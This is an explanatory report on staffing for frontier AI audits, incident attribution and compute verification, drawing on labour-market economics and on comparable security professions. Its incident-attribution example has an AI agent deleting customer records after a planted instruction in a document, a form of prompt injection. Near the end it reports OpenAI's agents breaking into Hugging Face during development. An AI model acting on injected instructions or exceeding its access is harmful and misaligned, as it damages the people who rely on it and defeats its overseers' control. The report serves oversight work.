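# The specialist workforce for AI auditing, incident attribution and compute verification

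## Three kinds of checking, and what a shortage of checkers means

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models. Governments, customers and rival states have reasons to ask whether these companies keep their safety promises, why an AI system caused harm, and how much computing power went into a new model. The companies hold many of the answers and have a commercial interest in what those answers are, so outsiders need to check them. The three kinds of checking are AI auditing, incident attribution and compute verification.

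People close to this work say it lacks staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for rapid growth in auditor capacity. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) says that British firms report trouble finding employees with the full range of skills. Such complaints can mean that too few people have the skills, that nobody has funded the posts, or that the posts pay too little. Training more people helps only with the first of these problems.

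### AI auditing

In an AI audit, outsiders assess an AI developer's systems, practices or claims against stated criteria, using evidence that the developer does not solely control.

Suppose a developer has promised to test every new model for its ability to help somebody make a biological weapon, and to let its safety staff stop a release. An auditor asks whether the company kept both promises for its latest model, and whether the tests were good enough. The evidence includes the test results, the model's version history, minutes of the meeting that approved the release, and interviews with people who attended. The company holds nearly all of this evidence. The auditor can repeat some tests independently, but even then the company usually has to grant access. Brundage and colleagues therefore include deep, secure access to non-public information in their definition of a frontier AI audit.

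Evaluation is one part of an audit. An evaluator tests a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards, and might find that it refuses 98 of 100 dangerous requests. An auditor also has to establish that the company released the tested version with the same safeguards, and that the managers who approved the release saw the result. Brundage and colleagues argue that testing a model in isolation cannot establish these facts, because risk arises from the software, the computing hardware and the company's governance together. A model can also do harm when only the developer's own staff use it.

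Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of increasing depth. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider the lowest level the best of current practice and the top two not yet feasible. Deeper audits need more expert time because auditors take less on trust and have more to check.

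AI assurance is the wider trade of measuring and communicating whether AI systems are trustworthy, and it includes consultancy, testing and certification. The UK roadmap treats auditing as one specialism within a future assurance profession. It estimates that about 12,500 people work in the British assurance sector, but describes independent third-party firms as a relatively small part of that market. The figure therefore gives little idea of how many people could audit a frontier developer.

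Financial auditors who use AI examine accounts, not AI systems. They may, for example, run AI software over a client's ledger to find suspicious payments. Some of their habits, such as documenting evidence and guarding their independence, would be useful in an AI audit, but these habits do not enable them to judge whether a safety test was sound. A count of job advertisements that contain both "AI" and "auditor" can easily mix financial auditors with people who audit AI.

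### Incident attribution

Incident attribution means establishing which system and which actor produced a harmful event, and what caused it. It begins after the event, whereas audits examine a company's standing claims and practices.

Suppose staff at a delivery firm arrive at work to find the customer records gone. The login used to delete them belongs to an AI agent, a system that can run commands without a person approving each one. The firm rents the agent from a supplier, which built it on a frontier developer's model. An investigator now has three questions to answer.

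- **Which system acted?** The investigator compares the firm's access logs with the supplier's record of the agent's actions at that hour. The login alone proves little, since a person with a stolen password would leave the same entry. The supplier may also run several models under one product name.

- **Who is responsible?** An employee may have typed a careless instruction. The supplier may have given the agent wider permissions than the contract allowed, or an outsider may have planted an instruction in a document that the agent read. Account records, messages and contracts bear on the answer, and so does the law on who owed what duty to whom.

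- **What caused the behaviour?** Investigators may know the system and the person who instructed it, and still not know why the model deleted the records when it could have archived them. They can replay the event on the same version of the model and change one condition at a time. If the deletions stop only when they remove the planted instruction, that instruction is the likely trigger. A model can respond differently to the same input, so a single replay is weak evidence.

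No single party holds all the evidence. The delivery firm has its access logs, and the supplier has the agent's settings. The developer has the model and perhaps a record of its inputs and outputs, and a cloud company may have the network traffic. An investigator who arrives late may find that one of them has already erased its logs.

The three questions also require different specialists. A computer forensics specialist may identify the system within hours, while a machine-learning researcher may work on the cause for months without settling it. Lawyers may need to determine responsibility, along with intelligence analysts if a hostile state might be involved. A claim that the world has too few "attribution experts" is hard to assess without knowing which question those experts would answer.

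### Compute verification

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI models. People measure it in chips, arithmetic operations or chip-hours (one chip working for one hour). Compute verification means checking a claim about where AI chips are and what work they did, without relying on the owner's word.

An AI developer might tell an international inspectorate that its data centre of 10,000 chips spent June answering customers' queries and trained no new model. If every chip ran for the whole month, the centre supplied 7.2 million chip-hours (10,000 × 24 × 30). A verifier checks whether there are 10,000 chips, whether they are in that building, and whether customers' queries account for all 7.2 million chip-hours. The evidence includes delivery records, electricity readings, network traffic and logs of the jobs the chips ran. Chip sellers, the data centre's operator and the cloud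 company that rents out the chips may each hold some of this evidence, so the verifier depends less on the developer than an auditor does.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, lists chip numbers, energy consumption and location among the things a verifier could track. It also discusses a system in which cloud companies, before renting a developer enough compute for a very large training run, would confirm that the developer had notified the authorities. Cloud company staff would then do part of the checking, and a count of government inspectors would not include them.

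Auditing and compute verification overlap. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists human-led audits as one of four routes to verification, alongside software, hardware and protection for whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues give a training compute figure as an example of a claim an auditor might confirm. One team could do both jobs inside a cooperative company, but verification between rival states draws much more on hardware security because the verifier has to expect smuggled chips and tampered instruments.

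### Market shortage and needs gap

A market shortage exists when employers want to hire more qualified people at the going wage than are willing to work for it. If employers would hire 50 auditors at the going salary and only 35 will take the job, the shortage is 15 auditors. *Occupational Labor Shortages* (Barnow, Trutko and Piatak, 2013) adds that the imbalance must last, because every occupation has some empty posts while people change jobs.

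Claims of this kind can be tested, and many do poorly. Veneri (1999), in *Can occupational labor shortages be identified using available data?*, examined 68 American occupations between 1992 and 1997, when newspapers were full of reported shortages. She used three criteria: employment growth at least 50 per cent faster than average, wage growth at least 30 per cent faster than average, and unemployment at least 30 per cent below average. Seven occupations met all three, but for six of them she found little or no other evidence of a tight market. The exception was special education teachers, whose pay rose 24 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for all occupations, and whose schools did report shortages. Veneri admits that her thresholds were somewhat arbitrary, but her results show that reports of shortages can differ widely from the data.

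Americans had earlier worried about a shortage of engineers. Blank and Stigler (1957), in *Demand and Supply*, found that engineers' salaries fell by about a third relative to the average employee's pay between 1929 and the early 1950s. Young engineers' salaries rose substantially once the Korean War began, but the long relative decline suggests there was no lasting shortage, since employers who cannot find engineers normally bid up their pay.

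A needs gap is the difference between the staff judged necessary for a task and the staff available, whether or not there is money to hire more. Economists have long been wary of this idea. Blank and Stigler set it aside because nobody agreed on how many engineers the country should have. Barnow and colleagues recount that an American commission on nursing, in its 1988 report, refused to define a shortage by clinical need because it saw no objective way to measure that need. They also quote the economists Kenneth Arrow and William Capron, who said that people who speak of shortages in this sense are really worried about "a shortage of demand", meaning that they wish somebody would pay for more engineers.

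This is a serious objection to every estimate of how many AI auditors the world "needs". The idea of a needs gap is still useful, though, because the public may want a check that no customer will pay for, and market data cannot show that such a check is missing. An estimate of a needs gap should therefore state who set the standard and what task the staff would perform.

### Arrow and Capron's dynamic shortage

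In a simple market, employers who can't fill their posts raise pay until the shortage ends, because more people apply and some employers decide they can manage with fewer staff. Arrow and Capron (1959), in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, used the American market for engineers and scientists to explain why this might take many years. Demand there kept growing while pay was still catching up with the previous increase in demand, and they called the result a dynamic shortage.

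Veneri summarises the causes they gave as a rapid and persistent rise in demand, a supply of workers that responds weakly to pay, and slow reactions in the market. The market reacts slowly because a firm has to notice that its usual salary no longer attracts people, then decide how much more to offer and for how many posts. Workers then have to hear of the better offers and act on them. Students and training institutions may take even longer to respond.

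The mathematics appears in a companion paper, Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*. For a single market it reduces to two equations. Let X be the number of unfilled posts and let e be the number of posts that employers would add each year if pay stood still. Let m be the number of posts by which a $1,000 rise in salary narrows the gap, and let k be the yearly pay rise, in thousands of dollars, that each unfilled post sets off. Then:

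yearly change in pay = k × X

yearly change in X = e − (m × k × X)

If the market starts in balance, unfilled posts rise from zero and level off at X = e ÷ (m × k). Pay keeps rising by e ÷ m each year.

In an invented example, employers would add 10 posts a year (e = 10), a $1,000 pay rise narrows the gap by two posts (m = 2), and each unfilled post raises pay by $500 a year (k = 0.5). Unfilled posts settle at 10, and salaries rise by $5,000 every year without closing the gap. If employers react twice as fast (k = 1), unfilled posts settle at 5, but salaries still rise by $5,000 a year. If pay attracts people only half as well (m = 1), because the skill takes years to learn, unfilled posts settle at 20 and salaries rise by $10,000 a year.

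Arrow built the full model for several linked markets because many engineers could also do the work of mathematicians or physicists. A pay rise in one market draws people from the others, so pay tends to rise in all of them. Similarly, if frontier developers compete harder for machine-learning engineers, an audit firm may have to pay its own staff more even if demand for audits hasn't risen.

### A regulator with no budget

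A regulator newly responsible for overseeing frontier developers might employ two technical assessors and have the budget for only two. If a panel of experts judged that it needed 12, the needs gap would be 10, but the regulator would have no vacancies to advertise and would put no upward pressure on pay. Veneri cites a definition by the researchers Walter Franke and Irvin Sobel that counts only positions with "budgeted funds". By that definition, the regulator would have no shortage.

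Training ten more assessors would not help an organisation that has no jobs for them. The graduates would have to look for work elsewhere, quite possibly with the developers. Butz, Bloom and colleagues (2003) argue in *Is There a Shortage of Scientists and Engineers?* that unmet market demand tends to correct itself through higher salaries, but a shortfall against what a nation is deemed to need does not. They warn that adding workers without adding jobs is destabilising.

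Now suppose the government funds all 12 posts but holds salaries to a public pay scale at half what developers offer. Nobody suitable applies, and the regulator has ten vacancies. In Arrow's equations k is now zero, so unfilled posts accumulate for as long as demand grows. Veneri describes the same problem in American schools that had to pay mathematics teachers on the common scale while private industry offered mathematicians more. The regulator's vacancies do not prove that specialists are scarce, because plenty may be working for developers. Evidence of a market shortage would be stronger if the regulator offered the going salary and still could not fill its posts.

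### How to estimate the staff needed

A simple formula turns a checking task into a number of full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is the work of one person employed full time for a year:

**FTE needed = (assessments a year × people × weeks each) ÷ productive weeks in a year**

"People" means the size of the team on one assessment, and "weeks each" means the time each member spends on it. Productive weeks are those left after holidays, training, illness and administration. A body that carries out six assessments a year, each with five people for eight weeks, needs 240 person-weeks of work, or six FTE at 40 productive weeks per person. The needs gap is this figure minus the staff already available, and it does not measure how many people employers are trying to hire.

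The staffing estimate depends heavily on the scope and depth of the checking. If deeper audits took ten people for 16 weeks, the same six assessments would need 24 FTE. There are also more assessments than developers. Brundage and colleagues want fresh reviews after major releases and serious incidents, because an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems. They also want auditors to automate procedures where they can, which would reduce the staff needed.

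The total number of staff can look adequate even when an essential skill is missing. Suppose every five-person team must include a hardware-security specialist, and the body employs six people, only one of whom has that skill.

| | Weeks of work needed | Weeks available | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hardware-security specialist | 48 | 40 | −8 |
| Other staff | 192 | 200 | +8 |
| Whole team | 240 | 240 | 0 |

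By headcount, the body has exactly the staff it needs, but it can complete only five assessments because its specialist does not have enough weeks for a sixth. If she resigns and a generalist replaces her, the headcount is still six but the body can complete no assessments. Hiring more generalists would not change either result. It is safer to apply the formula to each skill separately and treat the scarcest skill as the limit.

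Barnow and colleagues describe the same problem in official statistics, which count all American computer programmers as one occupation. An employer may be unable to find anyone who can write in a particular programming language even though the figures show no overall shortage of programmers.

Annual averages also hide peaks in demand. Six FTE are enough for six assessments spread evenly over the year, but if three developers release models in the same month and each release needs a team of five, the body needs 15 people for those eight weeks.

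## How security professions run short of specialists

Governments and companies have often run short of technical specialists in fields with longer records than AI auditing. Some specialists take years to train, some leave because they have too little regular work, and some can't find an employer willing to give them a first job. Engineering, though not a security profession, is the best-documented case of how slow training affects a labour market. American economists have studied its shortages since the 1950s.

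### Slow training and the cobweb model

In Arrow and Capron's model, employers stay short of staff for as long as demand keeps growing. Slow training adds another problem, because students who choose a subject for its high pay reach the labour market years later, when the pay may have fallen. Freeman (1976), in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers*, built this delay into a model of American engineering. It is called a cobweb model because, on a graph of pay against numbers employed, the market's path winds inwards like a spider's web.

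The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) uses the founding of NASA in 1958 to explain the model. Demand for engineers jumped, but a degree took four years, so at first employers could only bid up pay, and they complained of a shortage. The higher pay drew more students into engineering. In the model, those students all graduate about four years later, pay drops, and people start to talk of a glut. Enrolment then falls, and after another four years employers are short of engineers again.

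Whether the swings die out depends on how strongly enrolment responds to pay and how strongly pay responds to the number of graduates. Suppose every $1,000 of extra pay attracts 20 more students, and every 100 extra graduates lower pay by $4,000. If pay starts $10,000 above normal, 200 extra students enrol. When they graduate, pay falls to $8,000 below normal and 160 fewer students enrol, so pay later rises to $6,400 above normal. Each swing is a fifth smaller than the last. If 100 extra graduates lowered pay by $6,000 instead, the swings would grow.

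Syverson (1988), in *Engineering Undergraduate Enrollment and the Engineering Labor Market*, sets out Freeman's equations. Let N be the number of first-year engineering students, S the starting salary of engineers, A pay in other professions and G the number of new engineering graduates. Let R be national spending on research and development, and D the output of durable goods such as machinery. The constants a and c are all positive:

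N = a₁S − a₂A + a₃ × (last year's N)

S = −c₀G + c₁R + c₂D

Putting the second equation into the first gives:

N = a₁(−c₀G + c₁R + c₂D) − a₂A + a₃ × (last year's N)

The term −a₁c₀G produces the cobweb. This year's graduates are mostly people who enrolled four years ago, so a large intake in one year tends to reduce the intake four years later. Freeman fitted an earlier version of the model to data from 1948 to 1967, and it accounted for roughly 90 per cent of the variation.

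The figures that LeBold and Sheridan, in *Trends in Engineering Enrollments and Degrees Granted*, collected for American colleges show two large swings.

| Year | First-year engineering students | Bachelor's degrees in engineering |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1950 | 34,299 | 52,732 |
| 1954 | 65,505 | 22,236 |
| 1957 | 78,757 | 31,211 |
| 1965 | 79,872 | 36,691 |
| 1973 | 51,925 | 43,429 |
| 1976 | 82,250 | 37,970 |
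| 1982 | 115,300 | 66,990 |
| 1984 | 105,099 | 76,931 |

Returning soldiers filled the engineering schools after the Second World War, and 93,000 students started in 1946. By 1950 a record number were graduating, many could not find work, and the Department of Labor was predicting a surplus. New enrolment fell to 34,299. Four years later only 22,236 engineers graduated, during a boom in military and civilian research.

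The second swing began in the late 1960s. The space programme shrank, newspapers and officials reported a surplus of engineers, and by 1973 a third fewer students were enrolling than in 1965. Degrees reached their low point in 1976, when enrolment had already recovered. Enrolment more than doubled between 1973 and 1982. *Earned degrees in engineering conferred by degree-granting institutions* (National Center for Education Statistics, 2000) uses a wider definition that includes engineering technology and some skilled trades. By that count, degrees peaked at 95,828 in 1984–85 and had fallen by 23 per cent by 1997–98.

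Changes in pay were consistent with Freeman's model. Syverson found that engineers' starting salaries rose relative to other workers' from 1953, fell markedly between 1970 and 1973, and then rose again. When he extended the model to 1986, relative pay and research spending helped explain enrolment, but the number of young people in the population did not.

Pay was not the only cause. LeBold and Sheridan also point to government grants for veterans and to the exemption of engineering students from the draft during the Korean War. A simple cobweb model with a four-year delay predicts an eight-year cycle, but the low points in engineering enrolment came in 1950, 1962 and 1973, 11 to 12 years apart. Rhinehart's *An Analysis of Enrollment Cycling in ChE* found a cycle of about 13 years among American chemical engineers, with 2.2 times as many graduates at the peak as at the trough. Wars and federal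 budgets probably determined much of this timing.

Economists also dispute whether students are as short-sighted as the cobweb model implies. *The Engineering Labor Market* (Ryoo and Rosen, 2004) found that a model in which students try to forecast demand fits the American data reasonably well. Students in that model still respond strongly to career prospects, but they don't assume that today's salary will last. Employers can also shorten the delay through skilled immigration, which the National Academy of Engineering notes can add engineers within a year, making the swings faster and smaller.

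The delay in training specialists is undisputed, and it makes today's vacancies a poor guide to how many people a government should start training. If a government launches a training programme at the height of a shortage, the first graduates may enter the job market when there are already too many specialists.

### Nuclear forensics and irregular work

Nuclear forensics is the analysis of radioactive material, or debris from a nuclear explosion, to identify it and find out where it came from. It relies on radiochemists, who separate and measure radioactive elements. The United States wants these specialists available immediately after an attack or a seizure of smuggled material, but such events are rare, so someone has to fund other work for them in the meantime.

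For decades the US nuclear weapons programme gave radiochemists regular work, because its laboratories tested bombs and needed the debris analysed. Testing stopped in 1992. By 2012, when the National Research Council published *Assuring a Future U.S.-Based Nuclear and Radiochemistry Expertise*, only about 20 nuclear and radiochemists remained in the programme that maintains the weapons stockpile, far fewer than before the tests ended. Some of those who left had moved to environmental or materials science. Many others had retired without passing on much of what they knew, because there was no routine work through which to teach it.

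A National Research Council committee concluded in *Nuclear Forensics* (2010) that the national laboratories had too few people skilled in forensics and had spread them too thinly, and that a substantial share were retired or close to it. Universities were producing too few replacements, and the committee did not expect them to produce more without stable research funding.

The committee traced part of the problem to the way agencies paid for the work. The agencies covered only the extra cost of each forensic job and left the weapons programme to pay for the buildings, most of the training and the rest of the salaries. A senior official told the committee that "everyone wants to buy wine by the glass", although somebody first has to pay for the winery. Suppose a laboratory costs $10 million a year to run, and a forensics agency pays $500,000 for the analyses it wants while the weapons programme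 pays the other $9.5 million. If the weapons programme cuts its share, the agency's $500,000 can no longer buy the same service.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) started a graduate fellowship in 2008 to bring new people into nuclear forensics. Forty-five students took part and 40 earned doctorates, according to the White House Office of Management and Budget's page *National Nuclear Forensics Expertise Development Program*. DHS staff reported in *National technical nuclear forensics* (2016) that the wider training programme had placed 44 people with doctorates in national laboratories and federal agencies, a substantial number for so small a field.

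DHS nevertheless stopped recruiting fellows in 2015. The National Academies' *Restoring and Improving Nuclear Forensics to Support Attribution and Deterrence* (2021) called the decision surprising. DHS believed it had met a hiring target, which it wrongly attributed to the National Academies, and noted that one graduate had failed to find a job in the field. The committee behind the report replied that experienced staff keep leaving, so new ones are always needed, and that one graduate's difficulty proves very little. However, OMB lists two to four fellowship awards a year from 2017 to 2019, some of which may have gone to students already in the programme. The fellowship closed in 2021.

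Overall funding for nuclear forensics rose until 2016, then became less reliable as agencies moved money elsewhere. The 2021 committee warned that stopping and starting student support makes the field look like a risky career to academics and students. It recommended a "modest oversupply" of new specialists, and research projects to keep them in practice between emergencies. It also said the programme should be larger but did not estimate by how much.

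Some rebuilding has followed. Forensic Magazine's *University to Lead $25 M National Consortium on Nuclear Forensics* describes a group of universities that do research and train staff alongside the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for American nuclear weapons. NNSA still lacks a full account of the people it needs. The US Government Accountability Office's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026) found that the agency had begun but not completed an analysis of its science and technology workforce.

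### Cybersecurity's missing first job

Cybersecurity has steady work and plenty of applicants, but employers often want people who have done the job before. In a 2015 study of American job advertisements, the labour-market firm Burning Glass found that more than four in five cybersecurity postings asked for at least three years' experience. Some advertisements for junior posts even ask for the CISSP, a certificate that the professional body ISC2 grants only to people with five years of relevant paid work, or four with a suitable degree. Beginners can pass the exam but can't use the title until they have the experience.

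Each employer has a sensible reason to avoid hiring beginners. A beginner takes up an experienced colleague's time for months, can make expensive mistakes, and may leave as soon as she is useful, giving a rival a trained worker without the expense of training her. If every firm waits for another to train beginners, experienced staff become expensive while qualified newcomers stay out of work. In ISC2's 2024 survey, almost a third of respondents said their security team had no entry-level staff.

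More university places would do little to relieve the shortage, because the extra graduates would compete for the same entry-level jobs. The number of beginners a profession can take on depends on how many experienced people have time to supervise them. A team of two that is already behind with its work may have no time to train a third person, even if it badly needs one.

### Public pay and security clearance

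Public bodies compete for the same experienced people but have less freedom to set pay. Britain's National Audit Office, in *Government cyber resilience* (2025), found that one in three government cybersecurity roles in 2023–24 was vacant or filled by a temporary worker. Among specialist security architects, who design protection for whole computer systems, 70 per cent were temporary staff. Departments blamed civil service pay and slow recruitment.

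Staff must pass a background check, called a security clearance, before they see secret material, and this adds further delay. The US Government Accountability Office put the federal clearance system on its list of high-risk programmes in 2018, when about 700,000 background checks were waiting to be completed. Radiochemists at the weapons laboratories must also be American citizens, which rules out many of the foreign students in American graduate schools.

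Waiting for clearance keeps posts empty even when an applicant accepts immediately. Suppose a clearance takes eight months and the average employee stays for four years. If the employer starts looking only when someone leaves, each post is empty for eight months in every 56, or 14 per cent of the time. If employees stay for two years, the figure rises to 25 per cent, even if every job advertisement succeeds.

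Some staffing needs never become vacancies. GAO reported that, through the 2026 financial year, NNSA planned to request funding for about 200 fewer posts than the number in its own 2020 staffing study.

Public bodies can also lose staff faster than they can train replacements. Nuclear News reported in *GAO* (2026) that the American office that cleans up waste from nuclear weapons production shrank from 1,272 people to 856 between the 2023 and 2025 financial years, and ended the period with 45 per cent of its posts vacant. Officials at Hanford, its largest site by staff, told auditors that someone who had worked there for two to five years could still count as a new hire, according to the Exchange Monitor. By that standard, people who joined in 2026 might not be fully effective until about 2030.

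### ISC2's global workforce gap

The best-known figure for any security profession is ISC2's estimate of how many more cybersecurity workers the world needs. The estimate was about 4.1 million in 2019, 2.7 million in 2021 and 4.8 million in 2024. Politicians and training companies have often quoted it as the number of unfilled jobs.

ISC2 estimates the shortage by asking people who work in security how many staff their organisation has and how many it needs to protect itself properly. Its researchers scale up the answers using data on the number and size of organisations in each country, then allow for the supply of new workers. The result is a needs gap based on respondents' own judgement of how many staff their organisations need.

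Respondents to ISC2's survey have little reason to give a low answer, since the question doesn't make them choose between another analyst and other things their employer might buy. Small differences in their answers also become large once ISC2 applies them to millions of organisations.

In 2024, ISC2 put the existing workforce at 5.5 million, which would have had to grow by 87 per cent to close the gap. It had grown by only 0.1 per cent in a year. For the first time, survey respondents named lack of budget more often than lack of qualified people as the cause of their staff shortages. Arrow and Capron would have called much of this a shortage of demand for staff.

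ISC2 also sells certificates and training to security workers, which gives it an interest in reporting a large shortage. The survey still has some value, since security staff may know about risks that their employers prefer to ignore, but the estimate doesn't show how many more trained people would find work.

ISC2 left its estimate of the workforce shortage out of its December 2025 study, explaining that respondents now cared more about particular skills than about headcount. The change makes sense because one company may need a cloud-security engineer and another a digital investigator, but it ends the series that people used to track the shortage.

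Counts of actual jobs give much smaller numbers. CyberSeek, an American data project that the trade association CompTIA helps run, found about 514,000 job advertisements for cybersecurity work or skills in the year to April 2025, 12 per cent more than in its previous count. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 182,800 information security analysts in 2024 and expects about 16,000 openings a year over the following decade. CyberSeek includes network engineers and other staff who need some security skills, while the Bureau counts a single occupation. Neither source measures how many posts were vacant on a given day, and CyberSeek's total covers a year of advertisements, many for jobs that employers filled within weeks.

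### Privacy officers after the GDPR

A law can create demand for specialists on a fixed date. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires public authorities, and companies that monitor people or handle sensitive data on a large scale, to appoint a data protection officer who advises on the law and checks compliance. The EU adopted the regulation in April 2016 and applied it from 25 May 2018, so organisations had two years to find an officer.

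The International Association of Privacy Professionals, the main professional body, estimated in 2016 that the rule would require at least 28,000 officers in Europe and the United States, and later that year put the worldwide figure at 75,000. In 2019 it estimated that about 500,000 organisations had registered an officer in Europe, more people than any university system could have trained in three years.

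Employers could fill the role quickly largely because the law is flexible. An officer may be an existing employee with other duties or an outside contractor, and one officer can serve a whole group of companies. The GDPR requires expert knowledge but no particular degree or licence. Many organisations could therefore give the title to a lawyer, compliance manager or IT specialist they already employed. The number of registrations shows that employers filled the role on paper, but not how much time or skill the officers had.

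Combining the role with other jobs can also compromise it. In 2020 the Belgian data protection authority fined a company €50,000 because its data protection officer also headed compliance, risk management and audit, and so had to check decisions made by his own departments. If a law lets almost anyone fill the role, employers can meet the staffing requirement quickly, but the people they appoint may do much less checking than the drafters expected. Employers may be unable to comply by the deadline if the law sets a demanding qualification.

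### Police queues for phones and laptops

Police digital forensics units recover evidence from phones and computers. Inspectors of constabulary in England and Wales reported in 2022 that more than 25,000 devices were waiting for examination. The units had staff and regular work, but devices arrived faster than the units could examine them.

A backlog can grow from a small shortfall in capacity. If a unit receives 100 devices a month and can examine 95, the queue grows by five a month and reaches 300 after five years. Hiring enough people to examine 100 a month stops the growth but leaves 300 devices waiting. To clear them within a year, the unit has to examine 125 a month, but it needs capacity for only 100 once the queue is gone. Managers may be reluctant to hire examiners they expect not to need later.

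New examiners can make the queue longer at first, because experienced staff stop examining devices to train them. Meeting quality rules also takes staff time. The government's forensic science regulator expected police digital units to gain accreditation by October 2017, and many missed the date. Accreditation should reduce errors, but the staff who write the procedures and validate the tools for it are often the ones who would otherwise examine devices.

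Police units can shorten a backlog without hiring anyone by refusing weak requests or examining only the relevant part of a phone. A long backlog therefore shows that work exceeds capacity, but not how many more specialists the police need.

### When a profession has only a few hundred people

A full cobweb cycle needs a large and settled labour market, where students can see the going salary, can choose a recognised course that leads to the job, and are numerous enough for their choices to move pay. A profession of 300 people who came from other fields meets none of these conditions, and its salaries will hardly affect what school-leavers study. It can still suffer from cycles in the larger fields it recruits from.

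A global survey like ISC2's also depends on having thousands of employers who already know what the job involves. When only a few organisations employ the specialists, one manager's optimistic answer can change the total.

Irregular demand does more damage in a small profession than in a large one, where other employers can hire the people one employer lets go. Nuclear forensics lost expertise when a single programme stopped testing, and a few officials could decide whether its main fellowship continued.

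A shortage of people who can train beginners can also limit entry, however many apply. If 30 members of a profession of 300 have the experience and time to train one beginner each per year, the profession can take on only 30 people a year, whether 50 or 5,000 apply. The number of replacements it needs each year is roughly its size divided by the average number of years people stay. If people stay for ten years, 30 new entrants are just enough to replace those who leave. If they stay for only five, the profession needs 60 and begins to shrink.

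Pay limits, clearance delays and backlogs can affect a profession of any size. An office with one specialist can lose her to a better salary, wait eight months for her successor's clearance and fall behind in the meantime. A new law can have its largest effect on a small profession, since a rule that creates 600 posts would barely affect cybersecurity but would triple the number of posts in a profession that had 300. However, some remedies cost less in a small profession because fewer people need to be trained. The American nuclear forensics fellowship produced only 40 doctorates in about 13 years, but that was enough to matter in a field where one important programme had about 20 radiochemists.

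## How many AI auditors there are and how many are needed

AI auditing is a very small profession. Auditing a frontier developer takes several kinds of specialist, so a count of auditors has to start with the work they do.

### The tasks in an audit

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes audits of a developer's models, security and governance. Each requires someone to design the audit and to collect and judge the evidence.

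Model tests need the most varied team. The simplest tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and a machine-learning engineer can run many of them automatically. A benchmark can measure how well a model answers biology questions, but to find out whether the model could help somebody make a biological weapon, a biologist has to question it at length, because it takes laboratory experience to tell a useful answer from one that merely sounds right. Engineers work with the biologist because a model that fails on its own may succeed once they connect it to other software.

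In a black-box test, the testers see only the model's inputs and outputs. In a white-box test, they also examine its internal workings, which requires machine-learning researchers. Stein and colleagues suggest that these researchers may need security clearance when the model is very capable, because the results could show others how to misuse it.

Social scientists run experiments with users or analyse records of how people use the model to study harms that come from ordinary use. Guidelines from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, add experts in privacy, mental health, bias and physical safety to the list, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

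Security auditors try to break into the developer's computers and check whether an intruder or a dishonest employee could steal a model. Compliance auditors read the company's risk assessments and procedures and interview its staff. The same guidelines recommend that they also look at incentives, which could include whether managers gain from releasing a model early.

The people who judge the evidence have to understand more than one of these fields. For example, a test may show that a model refuses dangerous requests, while a security auditor finds that hundreds of employees can switch the refusals off. Somebody then has to decide whether the company's claim that the model is safe still holds.

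Stein and colleagues asked 11 people who work on such audits at developers, regulators, universities and nonprofits how many staff an audit of one model or one major update would need. The table gives their estimates, made in early 2024, of what an audit would require one to three years later if the risks proved high.

| Task | Main specialists | Staff for one model |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Machine-learning engineers | 3–8 for a week |
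| Questioning by subject experts | Biologists, chemists and others | 10–100 for a month |
| Tests for hidden abilities and tendencies | Machine-learning researchers | 10–100 for a month |
| Studies of users and of effects on society | Social scientists | 20–200 for a month |
| Judging the model evidence | Experienced evaluators | 3–20 for a month |
| Security tests and judgement | Security professionals | 3–8 for a month |
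| Review of training data | Data scientists | 2 for one to four months |
| Governance documents | Compliance auditors | 2–5 for one to eight weeks |

With project management and other small items, the low figures add up to about 230 person-weeks for one model and the high figures to nearly 2,000. The range of "10 to 100 people" mainly reflects uncertainty about the scale of the work. The estimates differ less on where the effort would go, with work on the model itself making up 86 per cent of the low total and 94 per cent of the high one. Governance and security audits take fewer people, and other industries already train staff for them.

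### Assurance levels and staffing

Staffing also depends on how much auditors verify for themselves. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels, as a baseline for frontier AI generally, and propose AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At AAL-2, auditors see more confidential material, rely less on the company's statements and examine the risks of the company as a whole.

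Suppose a developer claims that its employees use only models that have passed its safety tests. An AAL-1 team might ask for a list of the models in use and test one of them. At AAL-2, a governance specialist could interview engineers while a security specialist compares the list with records of which models ran. At AAL-4, the highest level, the team has to rule out serious deception, including false records or a secret model running on chips the company never mentioned. It would need digital investigators and people who can verify the use of compute.

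Deeper audits can also take longer. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before its release misses dangers that arise while the developer is training the model or using it internally. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Apollo Research says that a test of the final version could not have prevented this. It proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the developer for a period with access to internal material. Apollo Research supplies such evaluators and so has an interest in the argument, but an incident during development is good evidence for it.

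Any staffing figure for AAL-3 or AAL-4, the top two levels, is a guess, because neither is feasible yet and automation might eventually reduce the number of staff required.

### The present supply

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, listed 25 technical and seven operations staff in late November 2026, besides its leadership and policy staff. They don't spend all their time on audits, since METR also researches how to measure what AI agents can do.

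Six METR employees now work inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. If all six come from METR's technical staff, about a quarter of that staff works inside one developer. METR also reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report that autumn and agreed to further work at OpenAI.

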